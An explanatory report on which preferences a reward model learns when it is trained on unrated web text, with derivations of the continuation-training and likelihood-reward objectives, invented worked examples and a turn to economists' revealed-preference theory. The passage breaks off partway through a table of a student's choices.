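# Whose preferences a reward model learns from unlabelled web text

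## How a reward model can be trained on text nobody has rated

A language model is a computer program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a passage. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, by adjusting its parameters until the tokens that actually come next get high probabilities. They usually then train it further on example answers written by people. Its responses can still be unhelpful, misleading or unsafe, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), so most developers add another stage based on a reward model.

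A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number meant to measure how good the response is. Developers commonly build one from a language model, called the base model, by replacing the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a single number. They can then train a language model to produce higher-scoring responses, normally with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Or they can leave the language model unchanged, sample N responses to each prompt and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N. With either method, users see more of the kinds of responses that score highly.

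### Where the comparisons normally come from

Reward models usually learn from preference pairs, which are two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Liu and colleagues give a real example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on several language models. In the prompt, a user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that it is wise to check recent sources. The rater chose the Ramaphosa answer. That choice seems clearly right, but the answer is also longer and more cautious, and the label alone doesn't show how much accuracy, length or caution affected the choice.

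Collecting such labels in bulk takes a lot of organisation. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA gathered 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, hired through two vendors. Three to five people independently compared the two responses in each sample on a six-step scale, from one being much better to the other being much better, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet to check facts but could not use language models. The team then kept the three judgments that agreed best and dropped samples where even those differed widely. Raters followed written guidelines on what to consider, such as whether code contained enough comments. One vendor's raters gave firmer verdicts than the other's. Wang and colleagues suspect this is partly because of how the vendors trained their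 raters, though easier prompts could also explain it.

Most of this work is not public. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert says that a typical contract for human data costs around $500,000 and that much of the first batches is thrown away. Lambert also says that laboratories normally keep their instructions to raters private.

The result is not a reliable record of what people want on reflection. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments made under instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and points out that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer. Raters also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants rejudged the same pairs after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons, while random choice would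 give about 50%. The sample is small, and the question of how a system should use its memory of a user is somewhat unusual.

### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns these choices into numbers. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The model says that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 82%. If the scores were equal, it would be 50%.

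In training, the developer looks for scores that make the raters' choices probable, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to each observed choice. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, this loss is about 0.20 when the rater chose A. When the rater chose B, it is about 1.70, and the next update pushes the two scores towards each other. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would fit exactly as well, because only the difference enters the formula. A score therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt, and the resulting ranking depends on which comparisons went into training.

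The Bradley–Terry formula also treats a rater's inconsistency as random noise around a stable score gap. Leaving ties aside, a rater who picks A with probability 0.8 on each of two independent occasions will agree with themselves 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, which is also the figure in the memory study. The formula fits such a rater well. But the same 68% could come from someone who chose hastily on Monday and thought harder on Thursday, and the fitted scores would be the same.

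### Two ways of doing without raters

The formula does not require a person to have made the comparison. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, build preference pairs from ordinary web pages, a method this report calls continuation training. They cut mathematical web text into stretches of 1,536 tokens and treat the first 512 as a prompt and the remaining 1,024 as the response. For each prompt, the real continuation counts as chosen and the continuations of the other stretches in the same training batch count as rejected. In a batch of 32, each prompt yields 31 preference pairs, for a total of 992. The reward model trains on these pairs with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, plus a penalty that keeps scores from growing very large.

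The likelihood reward skips even this step. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward model, which they call the endogenous reward. They derive it using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour. The score for a complete response is a constant times the logarithm of the probability that the language model gives the response, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. If the constant is 1 and one response is ten times as probable as another, its score is higher by about 2.3, and Bradley–Terry gives it a 91% chance of being preferred. As Li and colleagues explain, a response that occurs frequently in the training data gets a higher likelihood and hence a higher reward.

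Developers can use such a model as it is or as a starting point. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025), for example, trains a reward model on unlabelled data and then refines it with labelled data. Here, "pretrained reward model" means any reward model first trained on unlabelled data.

One reason to train on unrated text is to save money, though this may be a weaker reason than it seems. Some datasets already use a language model as the rater, and Fan and colleagues estimate that a single GPT-4-class judge could label all 340,025 pairs in UltraFeedback, a popular dataset, for about $726. They give at least as much weight to the noise in human labels and to the possibility that people won't be able to reliably judge how future AI systems behave.

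The web-trained reward models did better on standard tests of agreement with preferred answers than the same models did before that training. Fan and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the supervision usually credited to human preferences "may already be latent in large text corpora".

Even if a reward model can learn preferences from unrated text, it is unclear whose preferences they are. People wrote the text, so it presumably reflects what somebody wanted, but nobody compared two responses and picked one. Fan and colleagues concede in an appendix that their training signal involves "no explicit human notion" of a better response. High benchmark scores don't show whose preferences a model has learned either. In the follow-up work on images, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), Li, Fan and colleagues report two reward models that tied on a benchmark but differed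 by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations because they had learned from different comparisons.

### The people behind one web page

Fan and colleagues print an example of their training text from a site of mathematics exercises. The reader has to find the height of a room whose floor is 24 by 48 feet and whose diagonal, from a bottom corner to the opposite top corner, is 56 feet. The page correctly gives the answer as 16 feet. Several people made decisions that shaped the page.

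One example of unrated web text is a maths problem that needs Pythagoras's theorem in three dimensions. The writer chose numbers that give whole-number results. One would most naturally expect the text to reflect the writer's preferences, and on the mathematics it probably does, because the writer wanted the answer to be right. Next to the answer is a request that readers report mistakes.

Somebody paid for the page, or at least keeps the site running. The paper shows only the page's text, so this example assumes that the publisher pays the writer a fee per exercise and earns money from advertisements. On that assumption, it is easy to see why the page also recommends online calculators, encourages the reader to watch a tutorial video and goes on to ten similar problems about boxes and rooms. These might all help a student, but they also keep the student on the site.

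A platform, in this illustration a search engine, determines who sees the page. It may place the page near the top for students who type in the problem, or on the fifth page of results, where hardly anyone looks. Ranking doesn't change existing text, but a publisher who notices which exercises attract visitors will commission more of that kind in the same format. Over some years, the ranking rule therefore shapes what text is available to collect.

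Some readers work through the problem, some copy the answer, and some leave after two seconds. Almost none write anything, so they affect the text mainly through the money their visits earn for the site. Other pages do contain readers' reactions. A second example in the same paper is a question-and-answer thread about a passage in Richard Feynman's physics lectures, which says that light takes a path where small changes to the path make no first-order difference to the travel time. A commenter sums this up as light taking the path of least time, the looser statement that Feynman's wording seems meant to correct. Continuation training treats both that comment and the more careful reply that follows as good continuations of whatever came before them.

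Finally, somebody chose to include the page in the dataset. The exercise page comes from FineMath, a collection of mathematical pages filtered from the public web archive Common Crawl. It is in the "4plus" subset, which holds the pages that the builders' filter graded more highly. The text is therefore unrated only in the sense that no one compared two responses, since the filter graded the page before any reward model trained on it. Converting a web page to plain text can also change its contents. In the printed example, the heading "Solution" is followed only by the request for corrections, so either the site never showed the working or the conversion lost it.

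### Three answers that can come apart

With these people in view, there are three main candidates for what a score learned from such text could reflect.

- **Considered preferences** are what a person would endorse with the relevant information and time to reflect.
- **Impulses** are choices made in the moment that the person would not endorse on reflection.
- **Producer incentives** are the payment, traffic or standing that a writer or publisher gets for a text, whatever its worth to readers.

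A student might reach the room problem late in the evening with homework due the next day. After stating the problem, the page could continue in three ways. It could show the working: the squared diagonal is 3,136, the squares of the two floor sides add up to 2,880, the difference is 256, and the height is the square root of that difference. It could give only the answer, 16 feet. Or it could withhold the answer and link to the video and the ten further problems. The scores below are invented, but each column is a reasonable guess at the scores a reward model would give if it reflected only that candidate's preferences.

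| Continuation | Considered preference | Impulse | Producer incentive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full working | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bare answer | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Links to more pages | 0.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

Under the student's considered preference, Bradley–Terry gives the full working an 82% chance of beating the bare answer, because the student wants to pass the examination and knows that copying won't help. Under the student's impulse, the chance is 12%. Under the producer incentive, it is 73%, because a reader who follows a derivation stays longer than one who copies a number. The publisher's interest and the student's considered interest therefore both favour the full working over the bare answer. They differ on the links, which beat the full working 88% of the time under the producer incentive and 12% of the time under the student's considered preference.

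All three candidates would rank the correct answer above a wrong one. A student copying homework wants the right number, and a site full of errors loses its visitors. This makes mathematics a fairly easy test, because a reward model could do well on questions with correct answers without showing which candidate's preferences it has learned. The candidates disagree about length, effort, tone and what to offer the reader next, where there is often no correct answer to check against.

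The candidates differ in why a text gets a high score, and therefore in what happens when a language model is trained hard to raise that score. The labels don't sort people into good and bad. A student might, on reflection, be glad of ten more problems, and a writer paid by the page may also care a great deal about teaching.

### Why economics bears on this

Economists have long asked when a choice shows what is good for the person who made it, and reward modelling borrowed some of its basic assumptions from them. Lambert writes that fitting a single number to people's preferences relies on a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that preferences obeying a few axioms can be represented by one utility function. He thinks essentially none of the axioms hold for the people who rate model outputs, because their preferences drift and depend on how the interface frames the comparison.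 Economists have raised related doubts about their own field. Lambert cites Amartya Sen, who argued in 1973 that a choice and a preference are different things, and Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1984 that people have preferences about their own preferences, like the student who copies the answer but wishes they were someone who wouldn't.

Revealed preferences are the preferences economists infer from people's choices. *How Are Preferences Revealed* distinguishes them from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. Considered preferences are an attempt to capture those same interests. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi similarly distinguishes actual from informed preferences, using drug addiction as an example.

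*How Are Preferences Revealed* also lists five conditions under which revealed and normative preferences are more likely to diverge: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times. The student at the exercise page faces most of them. The next problem is already on the screen, so the student doesn't have to decide to open it. The student is new to solid geometry and can't easily tell a good explanation from a bad one. The publisher chose which links to show, and the exam is still months away.

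## What the training objectives measure in a body of text

In both continuation training and the likelihood reward, the score depends only on how often texts occur and where, at least for an ideal model with unlimited text. Interpreting that score as the student's considered preference, the student's impulse or the publisher's income requires further assumptions, which differ between the two methods.

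### Continuation training step by step

Fan and colleagues cut their stretches of text from a stream of web pages joined end to end. Each stretch consists of a prefix, which serves as the prompt, and a suffix, which serves as the response. Token count determines where the text is cut, so a suffix can begin mid-sentence. If a stretch runs from one page into the next, part of the "real continuation" belongs to a different page. Fan and colleagues also describe a variant that cuts only between sentences.

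Number the stretches in a training batch, and write xᵢ for the prefix of stretch i and yᵢ for its real suffix. Every other suffix yⱼ in the batch gives one preference pair, with the loss

−log σ( r(xᵢ, yᵢ) − r(xᵢ, yⱼ) )

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. When the real suffix is 4 points ahead, it is about 0.02. The number of pairs grows with roughly the square of the batch size, so a batch of 8 yields only 56. The main experiments used 11 million tokens, or about 7,000 stretches, so one pass in batches of 32 yields around 220,000 pairs.

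Fan and colleagues give the penalty on large scores a weight of 0.01. The penalty fixes the overall level of the scores, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves free, and keeps the gaps between scores small, which they wanted because the pairs are noisy. With the penalty, the average gap between real and mismatched suffixes settled at about 4. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, also produced an average gap of about 4 on a sample of the same data.

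A reward model built from curated preferences already ranks text that follows from the prompt above text that doesn't. This ranking does little to distinguish the three candidates, because the student who wants to learn, the student who wants to copy and the publisher would all prefer an answer to the question asked.

The choice of rejected texts matters more. Fan and colleagues argue that suffixes from the same batch tend to share topic, vocabulary and formatting with the real suffix. The reward model then has to distinguish suffixes by whether they fit this particular prefix, because it can't rely on one being about geometry and another about football.

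### The ideal score is a ratio

Suppose that the reward model could give any score to any text and had unlimited data. Take one prompt x and two texts, a and b. Let p(a | x) be the probability that a really follows x, and q(a) the probability that the procedure picks a as a rejected text. The two texts can meet in training in two ways. Either a is the real continuation and b the rejected one, with probability proportional to p(a | x) q(b), or the roles are reversed, with probability proportional to p(b | x) q(a). The average loss is lowest when the Bradley–Terry probability matches the share of these meetings in which a was the real one:

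σ( s(x, a) − s(x, b) ) = p(a | x) q(b) / [ p(a | x) q(b) + p(b | x) q(a) ]

Solving for the difference in scores, and doing this for every pair of texts, gives

s(x, y) = log [ p(y | x) / q(y) ] + c(x)

where c(x) is the same for all responses to one prompt. The ideal score is the log of how probable a text is as a real response, relative to how probable it is as a rejected one. Li and colleagues prove a version of this as Proposition 1 of *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*. Their loss also compares captions across different images, so a single constant replaces c(x), but the ratio is the same.

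The preference that Bradley–Terry fits here is a guess about which of two texts is more likely to have come next. The answer depends on where the rejected text came from, and this dependence is stronger than in ordinary reward modelling. If human raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, a developer recovers the same scores whichever pairs the raters see, as long as the pairs connect all the responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when the raters' choices don't fit the formula, the best-fitting scores vary with how the developer samples responses. In continuation training, the ideal score depends on q, the distribution of rejected texts, even when the formula fits perfectly. Changing only the rejected texts, while keeping every web page the same, can therefore produce a different reward model.

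### Association with the prompt

When the rejected texts are real continuations of unrelated prompts, q(y) is p(y), the frequency of y in the corpus as a whole. The score is then log [ p(y | x) / p(y) ], plus the prompt term. This log ratio, called pointwise mutual information, measures how strongly y is associated with x. It is zero if y is equally likely after x and in the corpus as a whole, and it rises as y becomes more specific to x.

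Some of what publishers write to make money has no effect on such a score. A request to subscribe that appears under every kind of page is equally likely after any prompt, so it scores zero. But sales copy for a joint supplement appears mostly after questions about joints, so it scores well. How much the score reflects a producer's incentives therefore depends on how closely the producer has tailored the text to the prompt.

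A long page can fill several stretches, and if these land in the same batch, some rejected texts come from the same page as the real suffix. When the real suffix is compared with those texts, the score measures how much better a suffix fits at this point than elsewhere on the page. Anything constant across the page cancels, including the author's competence and the site's business model. If a batch contains rejected texts from both the same page and other pages, its objective is somewhere between those that each kind would give alone.

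Quality can cancel in the same way. Li and colleagues show this in a small model where each response has a topic and is either correct or incorrect. The prompt affects the topic, but a fixed fraction η of responses is correct whatever the prompt and topic. A correct response on topic t then has probability p(t | x) · η after the prompt and p(t) · η in the corpus overall. Dividing the first by the second removes η, and 1 − η cancels likewise for an incorrect response. If a topic makes up 50% of the text after a prompt and 1% of all text, correct and incorrect responses on that topic both score log 50, or about 3.9.

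A lot depends on the assumption that η is the same for every prompt. This seems reasonable for qualities that don't depend on the prompt, such as clear prose or honesty about uncertainty. It fits mathematics badly, because whether an answer is correct depends on the problem. "16 feet" is correct after the problem about the height of the room, and it presumably follows that problem more often than it follows other problems, which isn't true of "17 feet". An association score can reflect correctness when being correct means fitting the prompt. This may be partly why mathematical web text worked as well as it did for Fan and colleagues.

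Accidental differences between chosen and rejected texts don't cancel, however. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) works this out for search systems, which developers train with a similar loss. Describe each text by its meaning m and its artifacts a, meaning features such as style that have nothing to do with relevance. The ideal score splits into two parts:

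log [ p(m | x) / q(m | x) ] + log [ p(a | x, m) / q(a | x, m) ]

The second part disappears only if texts with the same meaning have the same artifacts on both sides. According to Li and colleagues, the conference version of Fan and colleagues' paper includes a related theorem that gives the weight of such a nuisance feature in the ideal score. Li and colleagues also encountered this problem when they trained a reward model with human-written captions as chosen and captions from a language model as rejected. The reward model learned to recognise human authorship, and did worse than chance at judging pairs in which models had written both responses.

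### Edited copies of the same text

For this reason, Li and colleagues mostly use edited copies as their rejected captions. A caption about two brown horses beside a red fence becomes the same caption with a blue fence. The two captions then have the same topic, author, style and length, and differ only in a fact about the image.

In the small model, the edit turns a correct response into an incorrect one or the reverse, and the original always counts as chosen. The original is correct with probability η, so the ideal reward gap between the correct and incorrect versions is log [ η / (1 − η) ]. If 90% of originals are correct, the gap is about 2.2, and Bradley–Terry gives the correct version a 90% chance of being preferred. With unrelated captions, the gap was zero, but here it reflects a difference in quality, without anyone having judged the responses.

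The method needs the originals to be right more often than wrong. Suppose that 70% of the pages about a supplement say it cures a condition, and the other 30% correctly say it doesn't. Edits that swap the two claims would teach the reward model to prefer the false one, by a gap of about 0.85. For captions, η is probably high, because the writer could see the picture and had little reason to lie about it. That is harder to assume for commercial health pages.

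If the training pairs only compare texts with edited versions of themselves, the loss doesn't determine how different texts rank against each other. For example, it determines how good advice ranks against garbled advice, and how sales copy ranks against garbled sales copy, but not how the advice ranks against the sales copy. A trained network will still score both, but their order depends on how the network generalises.

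### Where the assumptions fail

The proof requires that any text that can appear as chosen can also appear as rejected, and vice versa. Li and colleagues point out that their own training violates this condition, because a caption of a different image has essentially no chance of being the real caption of this one. The ratio is then zero or infinite, and the gap between the ideal scores grows without limit. The actual scores stay finite because the training penalizes large parameters and fits only a single linear layer on top of a frozen base model.

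Web text seems worse in this respect because a particular run of 1,024 tokens usually occurs only once, so no corpus can show how often it follows one prompt rather than another. The reward model has to generalise from similar passages, and which passages count as similar depends on the base model. The ratio is best understood as the training target, and a finished reward model may be some way from it.

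A smaller problem is that the proof treats chosen and rejected texts as independent draws. In Li and colleagues' batches of eight, one comparison in eight is between a caption and its own edited copy. They give an example with two responses where the independent comparisons alone would put the ideal gap at log 16, and including the others lowers it to log 11. The two responses stay in the same order, but the size of the gap no longer has a simple interpretation.

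The training objective can leave open whether a reward model favours longer or shorter text. About two thirds of the edited captions are exactly as long as the originals, and across the whole collection the rejected captions are only about 5% shorter. Yet with the same editing procedure, the correlation between score and length was −0.57 for a base model of 2 billion parameters and +0.44 for one of 8 billion. Even if chosen and rejected texts had identical length distributions overall, length could still affect the ideal score, because long texts might be common among the chosen responses on one subject and among the rejected responses on another.

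Developers use the finished reward model to score responses written by a language model, which are neither real continuations nor edited copies. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their score ranks such responses by how little they resemble an edited caption and does not measure how wrong they are.

### Deriving the likelihood reward

The likelihood reward uses no rejected texts. Li and colleagues at Nanjing University derive it in *Generalist Reward Models* by treating writing as a series of decisions. At each step, the state s is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the writer picks the next token a. They assume that each pick earns some unseen reward r(s, a).

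The soft Q-function, Q(s, a), is the total reward the writer can expect from picking a now and continuing well, including a bonus for keeping later choices varied. The bonus is what makes it "soft". A writer who maximises reward plus bonus picks each token with probability

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) / α ) / Σ exp( Q(s, a′) / α )

where the sum runs over all possible tokens a′. The constant α is the temperature. At a low temperature the writer nearly always picks the best token, and at a high one the choices are more random.

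A language model computes its probabilities from raw outputs called logits in the same way that inverse reinforcement learning, in the form Li and colleagues use, computes the probabilities of choices from Q. Their method finds the Q that makes the observed choices most probable, and next-token training finds the logits that make the observed text most probable. The two problems are identical, so the logits of a trained language model are already a solution for Q.

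To get from Q back to a reward, define the value of a state as V(s) = α log Σ exp( Q(s, a) / α ). The immediate reward for a token is the value of picking it minus the value of the state s′ that it leads to:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

This is the inverse Bellman step, named after the equation that links the value of a decision to the value of what follows. Taking logs in the formula for π gives Q(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s), and therefore

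r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

When one adds up the rewards over a whole response, the value of each intermediate state appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The value after the last token is zero by convention. What remains is

r(x, y) = α log π(y | x) + V(x)

Suppose α = 1 and a response has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and the values of the successive states are 3, 1 and 0. The reward for the first token is log 0.5 + 3 − 1, or about 1.31, and the reward for the second is log 0.2 + 1 − 0, or about −0.61. The total is about 0.70, which is also log 0.1 + 3, because the intermediate value of 1 cancels out.

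Next-token training doesn't determine the intermediate values. Adding 10 to every logit in one state leaves all the probabilities unchanged but shifts that state's value by 10. This moves reward from one token to its neighbour but doesn't affect comparisons between complete responses to the same prompt.

The total log-probability depends on length, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one. If each token had a probability of 0.5, a three-token answer to the room problem would get about −2 and a hundred-token derivation about −69. The likelihood reward would then strongly favour the bare answer. That would look like the impulse to copy, but it would result from the difference in length. Pointwise mutual information is less affected by length, because p(y) also shrinks as the text gets longer.

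There is also some evidence that scores computed from token probabilities are sensitive to wording. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin et al., 2026) studied implicit reward models, which compute a score from the probabilities of a language model trained on preferences. In theory and in experiments, these relied more on superficial token-level cues than reward models with a separate scoring layer. The likelihood reward is also computed from a language model's probabilities, so it may have the same weakness, but the result doesn't cover it directly.

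### Who the expert is

Whether the recovered reward is worth pursuing depends on an assumption about the people who wrote the text, not on this algebra alone. Li and colleagues assume that the data come from an expert who chooses optimally for an unknown "true reward", apart from the randomness that the temperature allows. Under that assumption, the expert writes higher-reward responses more often, so responses that are frequent in the training data get higher rewards, as they remark.

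This is a reasonable approximation when a developer has commissioned the example answers. The developer hired the writers to be helpful, told them what that meant and probably discarded bad work. Li and colleagues apply the same derivation to pretraining on massive web data, where it is much harder to say who the expert is.

The web has many authors with different aims. Suppose clinicians write 10% of the answers to a health question and include a particular piece of sound advice in one in five of their answers. Marketers write the other 90% and include a particular piece of sales copy in one in fifteen of theirs. The advice then has a probability of 0.02 and the sales copy 0.06, so the likelihood reward gives the sales copy a 75% chance of winning. If clinicians wrote half of the answers instead, the probabilities would be 0.10 and 0.033, and the advice would win 75% of the time. The result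 reverses because clinicians wrote a larger share of the text, even though no clinician, marketer or reader changed their mind.

Authors also make mistakes. A myth that many people believe appears often in text, and under the expert assumption that frequency counts as evidence of its worth. Observed behaviour alone can't separate people's aims from their mistakes. Even an author who makes no mistakes is pursuing their own reward, and nothing in the derivation links the "true reward" to the reader.

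The theorems in the paper also rely on this assumption. The first shows that, for any pair of responses, the Bradley–Terry preference probabilities under the likelihood reward and the expert's reward differ by at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the responses and ε is the language model's largest error in log-probability for any token in any state. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is informative only when it is below 1. For responses of 1,024 tokens and α = 1, the error would have to be under about 0.002 even for the rarest tokens. Real language models are unlikely to be that accurate everywhere, although their typical errors could be far smaller than the worst case.

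In their second theorem, Li and colleagues show that when a language model is trained to maximise this reward, the bound on how far it falls short of the expert grows in proportion to the response length, rather than with the length squared as it does for plain imitation. The shortfall is measured in the expert's own reward, so if the expert is a copywriter, the theorem bounds how far the model falls short at copywriting.

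Li and colleagues warn that a base model with biases from its training data could reward itself for false or harmful outputs that match its learned patterns, and they suggest occasional corrections from people or fixed rules. They also show that instructions in the prompt can change the score. Such instructions might help with the mixture of authors, since asking for a clinician's answer should raise the probability of what clinicians write, but it would also raise the probability of text by marketers imitating clinicians.

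### One health question scored both ways

The two objectives can rank the same two texts in opposite orders. Let x be the health question, A the sound advice and B the sales copy, with the probabilities from the clinicians and marketers above. Suppose also that A makes up 0.001 of all continuations in the corpus and B 0.012, because sellers paste similar copy under many different questions. These numbers are invented, and the temperature is 1.

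| | Sound advice A | Sales copy B | Chance that A beats B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability after the question | 0.02 | 0.06 | |
| Probability in the whole corpus | 0.001 | 0.012 | |
| Association score | log 20 ≈ 3.00 | log 5 ≈ 1.61 | 80% |
| Likelihood reward | log 0.02 ≈ −3.91 | log 0.06 ≈ −2.81 | 25% |

The two rows of scores differ by log p(y), the log of how common each text is in general. B is three times as likely as A after this question but twelve times as likely overall, so dividing by overall frequency puts A ahead by four to one.

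The association score does not measure whether a text is good for the reader. If the seller stops pasting B everywhere and writes it only for this question, so that its overall frequency drops to 0.0015, its ratio rises from 5 to 40. B now beats A 67% of the time, although it is just as bad for the reader as before.

Good advice can lose a comparison because it is general. "See a doctor if this lasts more than two weeks" is sensible after many health questions. If it has a probability of 0.05 after this question and 0.02 overall, its ratio is only 2.5, and the original untargeted sales copy beats it 67% of the time. Under the likelihood reward, the two are nearly level, and the sales copy wins 55% of the time.

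### From a score to a preference

Both percentages in the table are probabilities about which text followed the question, not which text anyone preferred. The 80% is the chance that A followed the question, given that one of the two texts did and the other came from elsewhere in the corpus. The 75% for B under the likelihood reward is the chance that somebody's answer to the question was B, given that it was either A or B. They can be read as probabilities of being "preferred" only because the Bradley–Terry formula has the same mathematical form.

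A high association score indicates that a text belongs with its prompt. This is useful for judging relevance, and for judging correctness in subjects like mathematics, where the right answer is specific to the question. Inferring that anyone prefers the text requires a further assumption, that the texts most specific to a question are the ones that serve the person asking it. Targeted sales copy is a counterexample, because it can be specific to a question without serving the person who asked.

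A high likelihood reward for a response indicates that people often write that kind of text after similar prompts. This is evidence about the writers' aim if they share one and are good at achieving it. It is evidence about what readers want only if writers want the same things and the amount of text each group publishes is an acceptable way to weight that group.

Comparing a text with an automatically edited copy comes closest to comparing better and worse versions of it, because the two are otherwise almost identical. If most authors got the altered detail right, the author's version tends to be better than the altered one. This still isn't an observed choice, because the author didn't consider the altered version and reject it.

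None of these formulas includes a term for the reader. The considered preference of the person with the health question can affect the scores only by changing which texts exist and how often they occur, for example because some clinicians cared about it or some readers paid for good advice. Impulses and producer incentives affect the scores in the same way, and nothing in the training objectives separates the three influences.

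## What economists require before reading welfare from choices

Economists face a version of this problem even when they can watch someone choose. They see which option the person took, and they want to know whether it left the person better off than the alternatives would have. For decades, most economists assumed it did.

### Revealed preference and Sen's objection

Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists study consumers through their choices, without guessing at what goes on in their minds. A shopper who buys apples when pears were also affordable has revealed a preference for apples. The method requires consistent choices, usually defined by the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, under which someone who picks x when y is available never picks y when x is available. If a person's choices satisfy the axiom on every menu, an analyst can put the options in one ranking and describe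 the person as always choosing the highest-ranked option available.

That ranking only describes behaviour. Using it to measure welfare requires further premises, which the economist Bernheim set out in 2016: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, our judgments come from coherent and stable preferences, and we choose to benefit ourselves. If they hold, an economist who wants to know whether Norma is better off with a salad than a sandwich only has to find out which she would choose.

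Other economists skip the premises and define welfare by choice, so that "the salad is better for Norma" just means she would choose it. As Bernheim notes, this view goes back to the origins of revealed preference. It avoids claims about Norma's mind, but we can't use it alone to decide which meal is better for her if she picks the salad at one o'clock and the sandwich at four.

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen objected to the premise that people choose what benefits themselves, and he separated sympathy from commitment. Someone who helps because another person's suffering upsets them feels better afterwards, so the choice still tracks their own welfare. Someone who acts from commitment knowingly chooses an option that leaves them worse off than another available one, because they think they ought to. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's point that a choice can be a compromise among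 considerations of which personal welfare "may be just one". An observer who sees a man spend Saturday carrying a former colleague's furniture can't tell from that choice whether he enjoyed it or would much rather have stayed at home.

Because of habit, people's choices can fail to reflect their welfare even when nobody else is involved. American visitors to London often look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. This doesn't show that they want to be hit. But an analyst who dislikes what people choose can too easily blame habit. Bernheim imagines an economist who claims that Norman, who never orders salad, really prefers it and avoids it only out of habit. Bernheim sees no reason to believe this if Norman wouldn't order salad in any setting. To disregard one choice, the analyst needs another choice by the same person to use instead.

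### Menus and ancillary conditions

By the 2000s, behavioural economists had collected many cases in which people choose differently from the same menu depending on how or when they face it. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008, final version 2009), Bernheim and Rangel built a welfare criterion that handles such reversals. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the menu of options the person could have taken, according to the information they had. The ancillary condition d is a feature of the setting that may change the choice but that someone judging the outcome would consider irrelevant. Examples are the time of the choice, the order in which the options appear, which option is the default, and an arbitrary number mentioned just beforehand.

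Bernheim and Rangel suggest deciding what belongs in d by imagining that a planner has to choose on the person's behalf. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so colour is part of the option. "Picked by Norma on Thursday" stops being true if the planner picks the car, so the time of choice goes into d. If an analyst instead included every detail of the occasion in the description of the option, each option would be available only once, and no choice would be evidence about any other.

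Some preferences can't be revealed by any choice. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, describe Norma, who must divide some money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally because she can't bear to be responsible for leaving the friend with nothing, but she would be delighted if somebody else gave her the whole sum. She can't reveal this preference by choosing, because if she could hand the decision to someone who would give her everything, she would feel responsible for that too and would split the money herself.

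Write C(X, d) for the options the person is willing to choose from menu X under condition d, and G for the set of choice situations that the analyst accepts as evidence, which this report calls the welfare-relevant choices. Then x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, when

y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y

In words, the person never picks y when x is available, though on a larger menu they might pick a third option over x.

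Bernheim and Rangel assume that G contains every finite menu under at least one condition, and that the person chooses something in each situation. It follows that P* has no cycles. Suppose that a beat b, b beat c, and c beat a. Then the person could not choose b from the menu {a, b, c}, because a is available, or c, because b is available, or a, because c is available. They would have to choose nothing, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out longer cycles. A planner who follows P* therefore can't make a series of "improvements" that leads back to the start.

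However, P* can leave some pairs of options unranked. If someone picks a over b, b over c, c over a, and a when all three are available, then P* ranks a above b and b above c, but doesn't rank a against c. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other criterion that never ranks an option chosen in G below something else on the same menu ranks fewer pairs than P*. Ranking the remaining pairs would therefore mean overruling some of the person's choices. If ancillary conditions make no difference and the standard axioms hold, P* is the same as revealed preference.

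### When the choices reverse

The student with geometry homework due on Friday can open a page with the full working, a page with only the answer, or a page of links to more problems. Suppose an analyst observes the student's choice from every menu of these pages under two conditions, on Sunday afternoon and late on Thursday night.

| Menu | Sunday afternoon | Thursday night |
| --- | --- | --- |
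| Full working, bare answer | Full working | Bare answer |
| Full working, links | Full working | Full working |
| Bare answer, links | Bare answer | Bare answer |
| All three | Full working | Bare answer |

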